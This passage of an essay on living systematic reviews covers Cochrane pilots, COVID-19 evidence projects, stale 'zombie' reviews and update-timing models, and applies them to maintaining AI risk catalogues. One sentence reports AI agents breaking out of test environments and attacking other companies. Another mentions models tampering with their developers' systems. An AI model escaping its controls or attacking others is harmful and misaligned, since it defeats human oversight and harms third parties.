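Human screeners also make mistakes, so they are an imperfect standard for judging AI. Flemyng and colleagues cite an estimate that a person screening abstracts alone has a 13% chance of wrongly excluding a relevant study. They suggest that AI could act as a second reviewer in rapid reviews, where often only one person screens abstracts. This seems sensible for living reviews too, because a small team could continue double screening without finding a second person every month.

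But living reviews have an extra problem with commercial models, because the developer may withdraw a model a year after the team tested it for the baseline review. This will probably be common, judging by Wolfrath and colleagues' figures. The team would then need to repeat its tests on the replacement, preferably using a saved set of records with known answers.

Published evaluations may not give review authors enough information to judge how well large language models work. Lai, Sousa-Pinto and colleagues found in *Large language models for systematic reviews were reported to perform well* that good results rarely came with safeguards that readers could verify.

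### Three outcomes and a status note

After screening the month's records, the authors report one of three outcomes to the managing editor, who then adds a public status note to the review's "What's New" table.

| Outcome | What the team does | What readers learn from the note |
|---|---|---|
| No new evidence | Leaves the review unchanged | Date of the last search; conclusions are up to date |
| New evidence that is unlikely to change the conclusions | Saves it for a later update | Date of the last search; number of studies waiting; conclusions are still up to date |
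| New evidence that is likely to change the conclusions | Starts a full update and keeps searching | Date of the last search; studies going into the update; expected publication date |

Under the second outcome, Cochrane calls the conclusions up to date even though the review lacks some of the latest studies. This saves the team from republishing for every small trial, but it also gives them a reason to judge a study unimportant, since that means less work. Cochrane requires the team to justify the decision. Its editors must approve it and can ask a peer reviewer for a second opinion.

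The third outcome takes longer. While the authors prepare the update, monthly searches continue and may find more studies. One of Cochrane's model notes describes an update due in July 2019 that would include three new studies found by 27 April. By 27 June, further searches had found two more, which would have to wait for the following version. Like an ordinary review, a living review can be out of date on the day a new version appears, but its readers can see what is missing.

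Editors keep old notes in the review's history, so anyone who relied on the review in a particular month can check what the team knew at the time.

Software has helped least with publication. Song and colleagues found only one tool for it, RobotReviewer LIVE, which covers all four stages but handles few types of study and performs unevenly on complex reviews. Language models can draft text, but Zou, Kim and colleagues (*Closing the screening gap but not the writing gap*, 2026) tested them on two questions about liver disease and found them better at screening than at writing. Peer review and copy-editing also take time. Cochrane lets peer reviewers look only at the sections that have changed, and authors can use software that highlights the differences between versions.

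After a year in living mode, the team reconsiders its search terms, sources, methods and membership, and whether the review should still be living.

### How much work the pilots took

Millard, Synnot and colleagues (2019), in *Feasibility and acceptability of living systematic reviews*, studied six teams by interviewing 27 people and collecting monthly surveys from October 2017 to July 2018. Three of the teams maintained the five Cochrane pilots, and the other three worked outside Cochrane.

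| Topic | Studies in baseline review | New studies found | New versions published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anticoagulants for people with cancer (three reviews) | 7 to 19 each | 5 | 0 |
| Fruit and vegetables for young children | 50 | 13 | 2 |
| Delayed antibiotics | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Zika virus and neurological problems | 101 | 96 | 0 |
| Following guidelines on brain injury | 22 | 14 | 0 |
| How common brain injury is | 66 | 18 | 0 |

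Authors spent between five minutes and 32 hours a month on each review, and screened between three and 300 records. For the Cochrane reviews, information specialists spent 30 minutes to six hours a month and managing editors up to three and a half hours. The team working on delayed antibiotics found nothing new and had very little to do, but its members liked being able to say confidently that the review was current.

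The people interviewed were mostly enthusiastic, and Millard and colleagues concluded that living reviews were feasible. The results in the table are more mixed. Teams were able to keep searching, but only the fruit and vegetable team published new versions. It did so every four months whether or not the new evidence mattered, and one member of a team that published frequent updates complained of "a lot of work for a diminishing return". The evaluation was also short, and the interviewers had worked on Cochrane's pilot programme themselves.

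It is unclear whether living reviews save work. Authors hoped that small monthly batches would be easier than a large update every few years, but Cochrane acknowledges that nobody had compared the two. Living reviews probably take information specialists longer. One said that searching for an ordinary update took one to five days every two years, whereas a living review took a morning every month. Those mornings add up to about 12 working days over two years.

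Several people doubted that they could continue without more money. One author called the work "a job that never ends", and an information specialist asked what would happen when a key team member went on leave. Teams outside Cochrane had no information specialist to run their searches each month and found screening especially burdensome. Classifiers that identify randomised trials were little help to them because their reviews covered other kinds of study.

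Language models may have changed some of this since 2018, because they can cut screening time and handle many kinds of study. Someone must still be available every month to check the results and decide what to do about them.

### Applying the cycle to an AI risk catalogue

Living reviews can cover subjects other than treatments. *Data extraction methods for systematic review (semi)automation* (2023) catalogues software methods and has no effect estimate. Its authors run automatic searches, daily for some databases and every two months for others. Every six months they decide whether to publish a full update, based on the number of new papers. In the meantime, readers can follow the screening and data extraction on a website. The first update added 23 papers, for a total of 76. The authors also reduced their list of quality checks from 17 to six and stopped updating a table on one set of techniques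 because researchers were using those techniques less.

The maintainers of an AI risk catalogue could work in much the same way:

| Part of the cycle | Use in an AI risk catalogue |
|---|---|
| Protocol | Transfers: maintainers can say in advance where and how often they will search, what they will admit and what would prompt a release |
| Baseline | Transfers: each numbered version can serve as the starting point for the next |
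| Search log | Transfers, but must cover company reports, government papers and websites as well as journals |
| Status note | Transfers almost unchanged |
| Yearly check of methods | Transfers, and could include the categories |
| Choice among the three outcomes | Needs a new test of what matters |
| Statistical correction for repeated analysis | Unnecessary unless the catalogue combines numerical results |

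The status note would be the easiest part to adopt. Version 4 of the MIT AI Risk Repository dates from December 2025. With a monthly note, users could tell whether the team had since searched and found nothing, found frameworks it had not yet coded, or stopped searching. An invented example might read: "We last searched on 30 November 2026 and found four new frameworks, which we have not yet coded. One describes a risk that may not fit the current subdomains. The next release is due in March 2027."

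The amount of new material looks manageable. The Repository gained nine frameworks between April and December 2025, or about one a month. That is fewer than the number of studies in the busiest pilot, but each framework can contain dozens of risks to extract and code. Finding the frameworks may be harder. Medical reviewers can search trial registries and databases with standard indexing terms, but AI risk frameworks can appear almost anywhere and under almost any name.

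Automated screening may also miss the frameworks that a catalogue's maintainers most need to find, which are those that describe unfamiliar risks. Missing a typical framework would do little harm, since most of its risks probably appear in others. But a classifier trained on a team's past decisions tends to favour documents that resemble the ones already accepted, and a framework that describes an unfamiliar risk may resemble them least. Recall could therefore be high on average but poor for new kinds of risk. Maintainers could test for this by choosing a risk such as AI welfare, removing every framework that mentions it from the training data, and checking whether the classifier still finds those frameworks.

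The three outcomes are harder to adapt. A medical review usually asks one question, such as whether a drug prevents strokes, and answers it with an estimate of the effect, which a new trial may or may not change. The Repository has 1,725 entries but no overall answer for a new entry to change, so the test of whether new evidence "changes the conclusions" would never trigger an update.

Asking whether a new risk fits the existing categories would be a weak replacement, because almost any risk fits somewhere in categories as broad as the Repository's. It would mean that a new risk could wait for the next content update unless it fit no existing category, in which case the maintainers might need to change the categories. Maintainers who relied on this test could report month after month that nothing important had happened.

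Evidence reports are closer to medical reviews because they reach conclusions. Each report reaches many, so its writers could apply the three outcomes to each conclusion separately. For example, a company that rates the risk of its models tampering with its systems as "very low" could check every month whether new incidents or test results would change that rating. Writers could also apply the three conditions for living mode to each part of a report. For instance, a chapter on cyberattacks might need monthly searches while a chapter of definitions might not.

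New evidence can change results more abruptly in AI than in medicine. A meta-analysis combines a new trial with all the earlier ones, so a single small trial rarely changes the result much. When a better AI model comes out, its benchmark score replaces the previous best score instead of being averaged with it. Monthly searches would usually be frequent enough to keep up, since the best time horizon grows by about 21% in a month at METR's doubling time. The searches would need to include developers' own reports and independent test results, because journal articles tend to cover models that are already old.

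## What COVID-19 taught about living evidence

Few teams had tried living reviews before 2020. During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers started dozens of them while new studies were appearing faster than anyone could read them. LitCovid, an index of COVID-19 papers, grew by about 50 papers a day in March 2020 and by over 300 a day in May. Some teams kept their reviews up to date for years, but many never updated theirs after first publishing them.

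### Two projects that kept up

COVID-NMA was a website that combined the results of trials of COVID-19 treatments and vaccines. NMA stands for network meta-analysis, a method of comparing several treatments at once, even when no trial has compared them directly. According to Cochrane France's *Rapport annuel 2020-2021*, its team launched it in February 2020 because ordinary reviews usually cover one treatment each and would have been obsolete by the time they came out. Every day, team members searched for new studies, and two people separately extracted the data and judged the risk of bias. Once a week the team checked the new data, reran the analyses and published the results.

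The team started work before it had grants. Cochrane France reassigned staff it had already trained, and it recruited former students, doctoral researchers and volunteers. At the end of April 2020 the World Health Organization (WHO) asked to use the data, signed a licence agreement and helped pay for the work. The WHO later issued its own living guideline on COVID-19 drugs.

Money and staff were still short. In *The COVID-NMA project* (Chaimani, 2022), a member of the team called the process "extremely resource-demanding". Software did part of the screening and analysis, but extracting data and assessing bias still took a lot of time. *Transparency and reporting characteristics of COVID-19 randomized controlled trials* reports that the team also cut back a side project on how well trials were reported, partly for lack of resources.

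The Australian National COVID-19 Clinical Evidence Taskforce wrote treatment guidelines for doctors. The first version, published on 3 April 2020, made nine recommendations based on expert consensus because there was almost no research. McDonald and Turner (2024) describe the Taskforce's daily routine in *Designing, refining and reflecting on 3 years of daily evidence surveillance*. Each morning one information specialist checked journals, preprint servers and email alerts, then posted the new studies to a messaging channel. At 9.30 the evidence team met online to divide up the work. Expert panels considered changes to the recommendations. A one-day delay could cause a study to miss that week's update.

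| | COVID-NMA | Australian Taskforce |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Trials of treatments, prevention and vaccines | Clinical care of people with COVID-19 |
| Searches | Daily | Daily |
| Updates | Daily or weekly at first, slowing to fortnightly in 2021 | As often as weekly |
| People | Cochrane France staff, partner centres and volunteers | A staff evidence team and more than 250 volunteers on panels and committees |
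| Size | 780 randomised trials and 96 observational studies | Over 200 recommendations |
| End | Updates stopped at the end of 2022; a map of registered trials continued to the end of 2023 | Retired in August 2023 |

Sources differ on how often the Taskforce updated its guideline. McDonald and Turner count 74 versions up to May 2023, but *Care for adults with COVID‐19* reports 106 updates in the first two years, and *Living methods for living guidelines* reports more than 130 over three years. The larger figures may include changes to single recommendations.

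Both projects could publish online as soon as they finished their own checks. Teams that published in the Cochrane Library had to go through its editorial process, which was much slower. The COVID-NMA team published both on its own website and in the Cochrane Library. Its Cochrane review of interleukin-6 blockers, drugs that dampen the immune response, came out in March 2021 and was first updated in June 2023, after the team had stopped updating the website.

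### One review through its versions

Convalescent plasma comes from the blood of people who have recovered from an infection. Doctors hoped its antibodies would help other patients. Cochrane published a rapid review of the treatment in May 2020 and then updated it several times, which few publishers of COVID-19 living reviews did.

*Review of Pharmacotherapy Trialed for Management of the Coronavirus Disease-19* reports that an early version of the Cochrane review on plasma covered 32 patients and rated the certainty of the evidence as very low. A later version covered 38,160 participants, but it was still uncertain whether plasma reduced deaths, according to *COVID-19: breaking down a global health crisis*. This is probably because only 2,079 of the participants, or about 5%, had not received plasma, which left few patients for comparison.

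Much smaller randomised trials were more informative. In one trial of patients with severe pneumonia, about 11% died both among the 228 who received plasma and among the 105 who received a placebo. By May 2021 a German living guideline strongly advised against plasma for hospital patients. *Key summary of German national treatment guidance for hospitalized COVID-19 patients* bases this advice on four randomised trials with 931 patients in total, which showed no survival benefit at 28 days. This result had moderate certainty, even though the trials included only about a fortieth as many patients as the Cochrane version.

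Other reviewers had reached a very different answer a few months earlier. Luo, Feng and colleagues (2020), in *Safety and efficacy of convalescent plasma therapy*, pooled nine articles and found that patients who received plasma were 43% less likely to die (risk ratio 0.57). A German doctor who relied on that review in December 2020 would have had to abandon its conclusion by May 2021.

The review's scope also changed. The first version covered both plasma and hyperimmune immunoglobulin, a concentrated antibody product, but by January 2023 Cochrane had a separate review of immunoglobulin. Iannizzi (2022) argues that a living review of a new disease may need different methods and inclusion criteria at every update. Authors could change these, even unintentionally, to favour a particular result, so Iannizzi asks them to report each change openly.

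### Thousands of overlapping reviews

By May 2022, PubMed had at least 4,000 systematic reviews on COVID-19, and researchers had registered over 7,000, according to McDonald (2023). Many covered the same questions. McDonald (2022) checked how complete and current the published reviews of the drug remdesivir were, then argued that researchers should adopt living methods faster because reviews easily go out of date when evidence builds up quickly.

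Living reviews also duplicated one another, even though one well-maintained review can replace a series of separate ones. *Recommendations to keep a living systematic review alive during a pandemic* reports substantial overlap in topics and aims, and only 34 of the reviews it examined (35%) had ever been updated.

Some teams did not know about each other. In *The evolution and adaptation of evidence synthesis during the COVID-19 pandemic*, Canadian researchers recalled that several groups had independently started producing daily or weekly summaries of the same literature for different clients. Seven months after Cochrane published the first version of its review of convalescent plasma, Luo and colleagues wrote that nobody had published a comprehensive systematic review with meta-analysis of the treatment. Cochrane may not have pooled its results at that stage, but the two teams were collecting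 much the same evidence. Duplication did not guarantee quality. In *Systematic reviews of convalescent plasma in COVID-19 continue to be poorly conducted*, Whear, Bethel and colleagues (2022) also found poor reporting, and called for closer cooperation to reduce duplication and waste.

### Unreliable early studies

Of the 129 studies the Taskforce used in its first year, 61 appeared as preprints. Excluding preprints would have left out some of the most important evidence. Results on hydroxychloroquine from RECOVERY, a large British trial, appeared as a preprint on 15 July 2020, and the Taskforce drew attention to them in its guideline the next day.

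Other early studies turned out to be unreliable. The Taskforce removed several studies of hydroxychloroquine and of ivermectin, an antiparasitic drug, after concerns emerged about their methods. Golob's *What does it mean to be 'living'?* uses ivermectin as an example of how adding evidence too quickly can damage trust in a review. Waiting too long can also damage trust, because the review falls out of date.

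An invented example shows how much one bad trial can distort a pooled result. Suppose that four sound trials have 400 treated and 400 untreated patients in total, and 40 people die in each group. The risk ratio is 1, so the drug has no apparent effect. Someone then adds a fabricated trial with 200 patients in each group, 4 deaths among the treated and 20 among the untreated. The pooled data now show 44 deaths among 600 treated patients and 60 among 600 untreated patients, and the risk ratio falls to 44/60, or 0.73. The drug now seems to prevent more than a quarter of deaths, although two thirds of the patients came from trials that found no effect.

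Some unreliable studies passed peer review. In May 2020 *The Lancet* published an analysis of hydroxychloroquine based on patient records, then retracted it within weeks because of doubts about the data.

Both projects therefore kept checking studies after including them. The Taskforce received alerts about corrections, expressions of concern and retractions. The COVID-NMA team searched a database of retractions and removed any retracted trials, as *Comparison of effect estimates between preprints and peer-reviewed journal articles* explains. Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist, built the team a tool that checked daily for new versions of preprints and matched preprints to journal articles. When a new version came out, the team extracted the data again and compared them with the earlier data.

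The Taskforce had a separate rule for press releases. When a major trial announced its results in one, panels could use it as background but could not base a recommendation on the trial until the data came out.

### New variants and new AI models

Some sound evidence lost its relevance because the virus changed. Manufacturers had designed the first vaccines against the original strain, and when the Delta variant spread, governments wanted to know whether those vaccines still worked and who needed a booster. The COVID-NMA team concluded that randomised trials would not answer this in time. According to Cochrane France's *Rapport annuel 2022-2023*, the team wrote a new protocol, trained a special group to assess observational studies and adapted the website to hold them. In most of the studies the team found, two widely used vaccines were over 80% effective against severe disease, with protection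 declining over time.

Omicron caused a similar problem for treatments. It cast doubt on whether monoclonal antibodies, which are made in laboratories and attach to the virus, still worked. The Taskforce had little direct evidence from patients with the newer variants, so it also searched for laboratory studies that tested this.

A trial of an antibody against the original COVID-19 virus stays accurate but becomes less useful once most patients have a different variant. A study of an AI model becomes less useful in much the same way once most users have moved to a newer model. Quick laboratory tests of antibodies and benchmarks of AI models can fill the gap until better evidence arrives, though they may not predict what happens in ordinary use.

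But biology gave COVID-19 researchers some idea of which findings would last, while AI researchers have no comparably reliable way to predict which findings about one model will hold for the next. For example, an antibody that attaches to a part of the virus can fail when that part mutates, whereas interleukin-6 blockers act on the patient's immune system and should be less sensitive to mutations.

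Old AI models also remain in use alongside new ones, sometimes for years, especially if their weights are openly available, so a catalogue cannot discard evidence about an old model just because a better one has come out. Developers can test a model before releasing it, whereas researchers could not run trials on patients with Omicron until the variant had appeared. Evidence about a new model could therefore be available on the day of release if the developer chose to publish it.

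For a taxonomy, the most important difference between COVID-19 and AI is that a new AI model may do things no earlier model could, and so create risks that fit none of the existing categories. When new variants of the virus appeared, reviewers had to add evidence and sometimes revise their questions, but each variant still caused COVID-19.

### Reviews that stopped without notice

De Silva, Turner and McDonald (2025), in *Cochrane's COVID‐19 Living Systematic Reviews*, followed up all 25 of Cochrane's living reviews on COVID-19. By June 2023, 13 had never been updated, eight had been updated once, and four had been updated more than once. Twenty were still labelled as living, including seven that had not been updated for more than a year.

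De Silva and colleagues compared 16 of the reviews with the Taskforce's list of trials. The reviews had considered 118 relevant trials and listed four more as awaiting assessment. They left out another 119 that might have qualified. Most of these came out after the latest version of the review, but 49 appeared while the review was waiting for publication.

Editorial delays got much worse during the pandemic. Of 19 versions submitted before October 2021, 18 came out within three months. None of the 13 submitted later came out that quickly, and ten took more than six months. Review authors interviewed by De Silva and colleagues blamed changes in Cochrane's editorial process for much of the delay, but also mentioned lost funding, fading urgency and having to return to their normal jobs. One team reviewing diagnostic tests gave up because new low-quality studies kept appearing without improving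 the answer.

Several authors thought their conclusions were still correct despite the missing trials. They may have been right, but six of the 12 reviews that published updates reported that their conclusions had changed. That proportion is much higher than the 3% to 9% for Cochrane updates in general, although some teams had planned to update only when their conclusions changed, which would raise it.

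Only one of the 20 reviews still in living mode let readers see studies found after publication, through a public spreadsheet. Readers of the other 19 could not judge for themselves whether the review was current. "We do not need further updates, but there is no way to show that," one author said. De Silva and colleagues call reviews that are living in name only "zombie" reviews.

The problem extended beyond Cochrane. *Scope, Prospects, and Limitations of Living Systematic Reviews in Medical Literature* (Natarajan, Harshini and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey of 76 living reviews on various subjects. Among those with a fixed schedule, 42% had gone more than three times the planned interval without an update. None of the 76 carried a retirement notice.

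Some other COVID-19 projects did announce that they were ending. The COVID-19 Open Access Project said on its *COAP status* page that it would stop updating its database on 28 February 2022, and recommended WHO's instead. The Norwegian Institute of Public Health shared its data with another group when it closed its evidence map, according to its *Map of COVID-19 evidence*.

Many living reviews had also been poorly planned from the start. In *Compliance with existing standards*, Golob, Leinberger-Jabari and colleagues compared all 23 Cochrane living reviews published by June 2022 with 23 chosen at random from 113 published elsewhere. They checked whether each review met Cochrane's three conditions for living mode and whether it included five items from its guidance on running a living review, such as how often to search and when to stop.

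| | Cochrane reviews | Other reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly met all three conditions | 43% | 0% |
| Met at least three of the five items | 83% | 9% |
| Met all five items | 26% | 0% |

The comparison favours Cochrane, because Cochrane set the standards and other authors may not have known about them. It also measures only what authors wrote, so it misses monthly searches that a team didn't report and counts detailed plans that a team later abandoned. In De Silva's study, six reviews had stated plans for updates every four to six months, but only one was updated on schedule.

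Golob and colleagues repeated the exercise for reviews published between January 2025 and January 2026. Four of five Cochrane reviews and one of five other reviews now met all three conditions. This may be a sign of improvement, but ten reviews are too few to be sure.

### What living guidelines achieved

At its best, living evidence quickly reached the people who needed it. The Taskforce's evidence team often had important studies within hours of publication, and users viewed its guidelines over 1.6 million times. Forty-six WHO documents refer to COVID-NMA, and both the Taskforce and Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence used its data. Natarajan and colleagues report that the Pan American Health Organization's living review of treatments grew from 44 studies to 924 randomised trials over 48 updates.

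Continuous updating also produced some firm answers. By September 2022, COVID-NMA had combined 18 trials of the interleukin-6 blocker tocilizumab, with 7,454 participants in total. The risk ratio for death was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.81 to 0.94), and the team rated the evidence as high-certainty. These results don't show how many patients received better treatment because of the updating. *Implications of living evidence syntheses in health policy* cites evaluations in which living syntheses supported evidence-based care and increased clinicians' confidence, but confidence is only an indirect measure of success.

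Many living reviews had little visible effect on guidelines. Golob and colleagues found that clinical guidelines had cited only ten of the 46 living reviews they studied (22%). They looked only at the first living version of each review and relied on PubMed's records, so the true share may be higher. One author told De Silva and colleagues that policymakers had treated living reviews "as just another study". The Taskforce and COVID-NMA probably did better partly because they worked closely with the organisations that used their results.

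### Funding, scope and preprints in an AI risk catalogue

An AI risk catalogue needs money for upkeep as well as for its launch. Enthusiasm and volunteers were enough to start COVID-NMA, but De Silva's interviews show that teams quickly lose momentum when funding ends and other work resumes. Hilda Bastian, who was involved in Cochrane's early years, writes in *What's Happening When Living Systematic Reviews…Stop?* (2022) that she knows of only one large non-commercial project that has kept evidence summaries up to date for decades. It belongs to the US National Cancer Institute, which had a mandate from Congress.

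The organisations that rely on a catalogue could pay for it, as WHO helped to pay for COVID-NMA. This would create a conflict of interest if the main users were AI companies, because they would be funding a list of the dangers of their own products. Cochrane avoids such conflicts by refusing private funding. Government funding would be safer, ideally lasting several years and covering a permanent employee to run the searches.

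Maintainers should also limit what they monitor closely. McDonald and Turner credit the Taskforce's clear scope for making daily searches manageable. The Taskforce left out vaccines and testing, relied mainly on randomised trials for its treatment recommendations, and used other groups' living reviews for subjects such as pregnancy. It also dropped sources in which it no longer found anything new. Maintainers of an AI catalogue could do the same by searching often for evidence on fast-moving risks, such as cyberattacks, and relying on specialist databases for others. They would need to tell readers which parts they were no longer monitoring.

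Excluding preprints would be a mistake because, judging by Iacono's sample, waiting for journal articles would add almost a year to an already long delay. Maintainers can admit preprints but label them, check regularly for new versions and withdrawals, and record which entries depend on each one. They could treat a company's announcement about its own model as the Taskforce treated press releases, as a reason to look for evidence but not to change a risk rating until the company publishes its methods and results. Reports of serious incidents may need an exception, since waiting could be dangerous.

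A withdrawn study would affect different catalogues in different ways. In an evidence report, it could distort an estimate or a risk rating, as a fabricated trial can distort a meta-analysis. The MIT AI Risk Repository does not rate risks, so a withdrawn framework would mainly affect its counts. Its maintainers could remove the framework from those counts and keep any risk that other sources also describe.

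## Deciding when to update

When maintainers find new evidence, they have to decide whether it justifies a new version. Updates make work for them and for the catalogue's users, but users are left with out-of-date information if maintainers wait.

### Garner's framework

Cochrane has changed its own rule twice. It first aimed to update reviews whenever new evidence appeared, then every two years, and finally according to need and priority. In June 2014 it held a two-day workshop in Canada, where review authors, editors, statisticians and guideline developers tried to agree on a common approach. Garner, Hopewell and colleagues (2016), in *When and how to update systematic reviews*, published the result. They concluded that "mechanical rules appear unworkable" and proposed a sequence of questions to ask about each review:

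| Question | If the answer is no |
|---|---|
| Does the review still address a question that matters? | Stop updating it |
| Did it use sound methods? | Start again with a new protocol |
| Are there new studies, new methods or new facts about the old studies? | Keep watching |
| Would they change the findings or the review's credibility enough to justify the work? | Postpone the update and keep watching |

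A question can still matter after researchers have answered it. Cochrane's review of vitamin C for preventing colds includes more than 29 trials and found little or no effect, but Garner and colleagues count the question as current because the public is still interested. A 2001 review compared two rehydration solutions for children with diarrhoea. Garner and colleagues count that question as closed because the World Health Organization recommended the better solution and countries around the world adopted it.

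New methods can also justify an update. A review of iron supplements and malaria reported "no significant difference" between iron and placebo, which could have meant that iron was safe or that the evidence was too weak to tell. An update then rated the certainty of the evidence and concluded with high certainty that iron does not cause extra cases of malaria.

The last question in the table is the hardest, because the authors have to predict the result of work they have not done. Garner and colleagues list several tools that can help. In the Ottawa method, authors use a review's three largest and three most recent trials to run a simple search for similar studies, then check whether the new results would change the size or significance of the effect. In the RAND method, they search five major journals and the US drug regulator's website, then ask experts whether the conclusions still hold.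 Value of information analysis compares the health benefit expected from an update with the days of work it would take. Few outside teams had tested any of these tools.

Authors can also use their judgement. *Exploring perspectives of interest‐holders on the use of health and genomic data*, a 2026 review of attitudes to research on dead people's data, used Garner's checklist to justify an update. The review team knew of new studies and made a reasonable guess that data sharing during the pandemic and the growing use of AI might have brought new views to light. In *Chapter IV* of Cochrane's handbook, Cumpston and Flemyng (2024) accept that there is no consensus on when to update and leave the decision to authors who know the field.

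The framework's most useful test for an AI risk catalogue is credibility. The MIT AI Risk Repository has no overall conclusion that could change, but users would stop trusting it if it left out a widely reported danger, even one that fitted an existing category. Garner and colleagues describe a similar case in medicine, where a trial of deworming in two million children confirmed the findings of an existing review. The reviewers updated it anyway, because leaving out such a large trial would have made the review look unreliable. The weakness of this test is that it favours risks that make the news.

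### Calendars and triggers

Maintainers can update a catalogue on a fixed schedule, such as every quarter or every year, or they can use update triggers. An update trigger is a condition, set in advance, that starts an update when it is met.

In 2011, Cochrane's handbook still asked for reviews to be updated every two years, but review teams struggled to keep to this schedule, and many of their updates changed little. *Time-to-update of systematic reviews relative to the availability of new evidence* followed 682 Cochrane reviews published in 2010. By June 2017, teams had updated only 293 of them (43%). Of the updated reviews, 204 had a meta-analysis of the primary outcome. In 111 of those, the update added no new trials to that analysis, and only eight of the 204 changed their conclusions.

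Cumpston and Flemyng tell authors to publish an update even when it finds nothing new, because readers learn that the review is current. A dated status note would give readers the same information for much less work.

Updating on a fixed schedule also leaves new risks unlisted between releases. If a catalogue comes out every January, a risk that emerges in February is not added for eleven months. But a fixed schedule lets users plan for the next version and funders budget for it, and anyone can see when it is late.

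Triggers avoid the long wait, but only for events that the maintainers anticipated and are watching for. They can miss gradual change, such as a dozen small improvements in AI-written scams, none of which seems important enough alone to prompt an update. They also make it hard to tell whether a catalogue with no recent updates is current or abandoned. The people who decide whether a trigger has been met would usually have to do the update themselves, which gives them a reason to decide that it hasn't.

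Scheduled and triggered updates work better together. Maintainers can search for evidence on a calendar, use triggers to release urgent changes early, and set a maximum interval between versions in case no trigger is met.

### How long to wait: an illustration

A simple model helps show how long that maximum interval should be. The numbers are invented, and the units could be days of work or thousands of dollars.

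Suppose that changes worth recording arrive at a steady rate of *r* a month, and that each one costs society *k* for every month it is missing from the catalogue. Each update costs its makers *C* and its users *S*. If updates come every *T* months, the cost of updating averages (*C* + *S*)/*T* a month. Over the same period *rT* changes arrive, and each is missing for *T*/2 months on average, so missing changes cost *krT*/2 a month. The total is:

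(*C* + *S*)/*T* + *krT*/2

Longer intervals reduce the first term and increase the second. The total is lowest when the two are equal, which gives:

*T* = √(2(*C* + *S*)/(*kr*))

Let *C* be 10, *S* 30, *k* 1 and *r* 5. The best interval is then √(80/5), or four months.

| Months between updates | Monthly cost of updating | Monthly cost of missing changes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 2.5 | 42.5 |
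| 2 | 20 | 5 | 25 |
| 4 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| 8 | 5 | 20 | 25 |
| 12 | 3.3 | 30 | 33.3 |

The exact interval is not critical, since updating at twice or half the best rate raises the total cost by only a quarter. Users' costs matter more, since the best interval would fall to two months if an update cost them nothing.

This is a reason to treat content updates and category changes differently. *S* is small for a content update and large for a category change, after which users may have to recheck their old records. Category changes are also needed less often. Suppose only one in 25 changes in the example needs a new or altered category. With *S* at zero for content updates and 30 for category changes, the best schedule under the model is a content update about every two months and a category change about every 20 months. The combined cost is 13.8 a month, compared with 20 when every update may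 change the categories.

The model assumes that each update catches every change so far, but a catalogue built from published frameworks will lack risks that nobody has written up. It also assumes a steady rate of change, although AI developments often come in bursts. If the rate doubled, the best interval would shrink by about 30%. Nobody has measured *k* for an AI risk, and *S* is hard to estimate because most users never tell the maintainers what an update cost them.

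The model is least reliable when one missed change could be catastrophic. Suppose one change in 500 costs 1,000 for each month it is missing, while the others still cost 1. The average monthly cost per missing change rises to about 3, so the best interval falls from 4 months to 2.3. Even at that interval, the dangerous change would be missing for more than a month on average, at a cost of about 1,150, when an immediate update would have cost 40.

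Maintainers who recognise such a change should release it at once. In the model, an extra update is worthwhile if the monthly loss from leaving the change out, multiplied by the months until the next release, is greater than *C* + *S*. With two months to go, the loss must be more than 20 a month. This rule fails if the harm is irreversible, because the damage may be done in the first week. It would then be better to set a maximum delay, such as a few days for a public warning, and accept some false alarms.

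### Schedules in practice

Most of the main publications combine a slow, thorough report with something faster:

| Publication | Planned schedule | Record up to early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | Full editions with shorter Key Updates in between | Full editions in January 2025 and February 2026; Key Updates in October and November 2025 |
| UN scientific panel | Annual reports and thematic briefs | Preliminary report in July 2026; next annual report planned for May 2027 |
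| AI100 | A report every five years | Third report in 2026 |
| MIT AI Risk Repository | Quarterly updates during 2025 | Updates in April and December 2025 |

A full edition of the International AI Safety Report takes many people to produce. The second edition involved over 100 experts and an advisory panel with nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). Key Updates reduce the work by each covering one part of the subject. The first covered capabilities and their implications for risk, and the second covered safeguards and risk management. According to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Second key update* (2025), the second update's main findings were that 12 companies had published safety frameworks for their most advanced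 models in 2025, but that safeguards against misuse were still vulnerable to sophisticated attacks.

The Key Updates were unevenly spaced. The first came almost nine months after the original report, the second six weeks later, and the new edition ten weeks after that. In AAP's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, the report's chair, Yoshua Bengio, said the aim was to provide timely updates continually. No Key Update appears to have come out in the ten months since the February 2026 edition, although AI agents have broken out of test environments and attacked other companies in that time.

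The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July 2026, five days before governments met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Its next annual report is meant to inform the second Dialogue, in New York. The panel also plans thematic briefs on "emerging or fast-moving issues", which could work like triggered updates, but its announcement sets no condition for issuing one. The *Preliminary Report* warns that by the time evidence about AI is clear, it may be too late to act on it. This is a reason to decide in advance how much evidence is enough to issue a brief.

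AI100, the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence at Stanford University, is deliberately much slower, returning to the same standing questions every five years. Smith (2026), in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*, describes how the latest panel answered 12 of them and compared the results with those of the 2021 panel. Fixed questions make long-term change easier to see. For example, the panel reports that military AI has gone from speculation to a major force in active conflicts. But a report every five years is too infrequent to give timely warning of new risks, and the panel says that few people predicted in 2021 where AI would be today. Stanford also publishes the AI Index, which grew out of AI100 and appears more often. Its ninth edition is Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026).

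The Repository is the clearest case of a missed update schedule. In December 2024 the MIT AI Risk Initiative said it intended to release an update every quarter in 2025, with new frameworks and any resulting changes to risk definitions. It released two of the four, in April and December. The gap between versions grew from four months to eight, and a year after the December release there is no sign of version 5. The April version added a subdomain, which partly met the team's "stretch goal" of changing the categories.

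Staffing may be part of the explanation. Since version 2, one person has extracted and coded the risks in each update, consulting the rest of the team about difficult cases. The team was also building other things, including a tool launched in 2026 that links risks to incidents and governance documents. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Introducing the AI Risk Navigator* mentions three more datasets in development. New tools are useful, but if nobody updates the list of risks, they spread an ageing list more widely.

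The International AI Safety Report and the UN panel also have an advantage over the Repository because they time their main reports for international meetings. A late report would embarrass its authors and leave delegates without it. Catalogue maintainers could create similar pressure by agreeing a delivery date with a regulator or standards body that needs the new version.

### Three possible triggers

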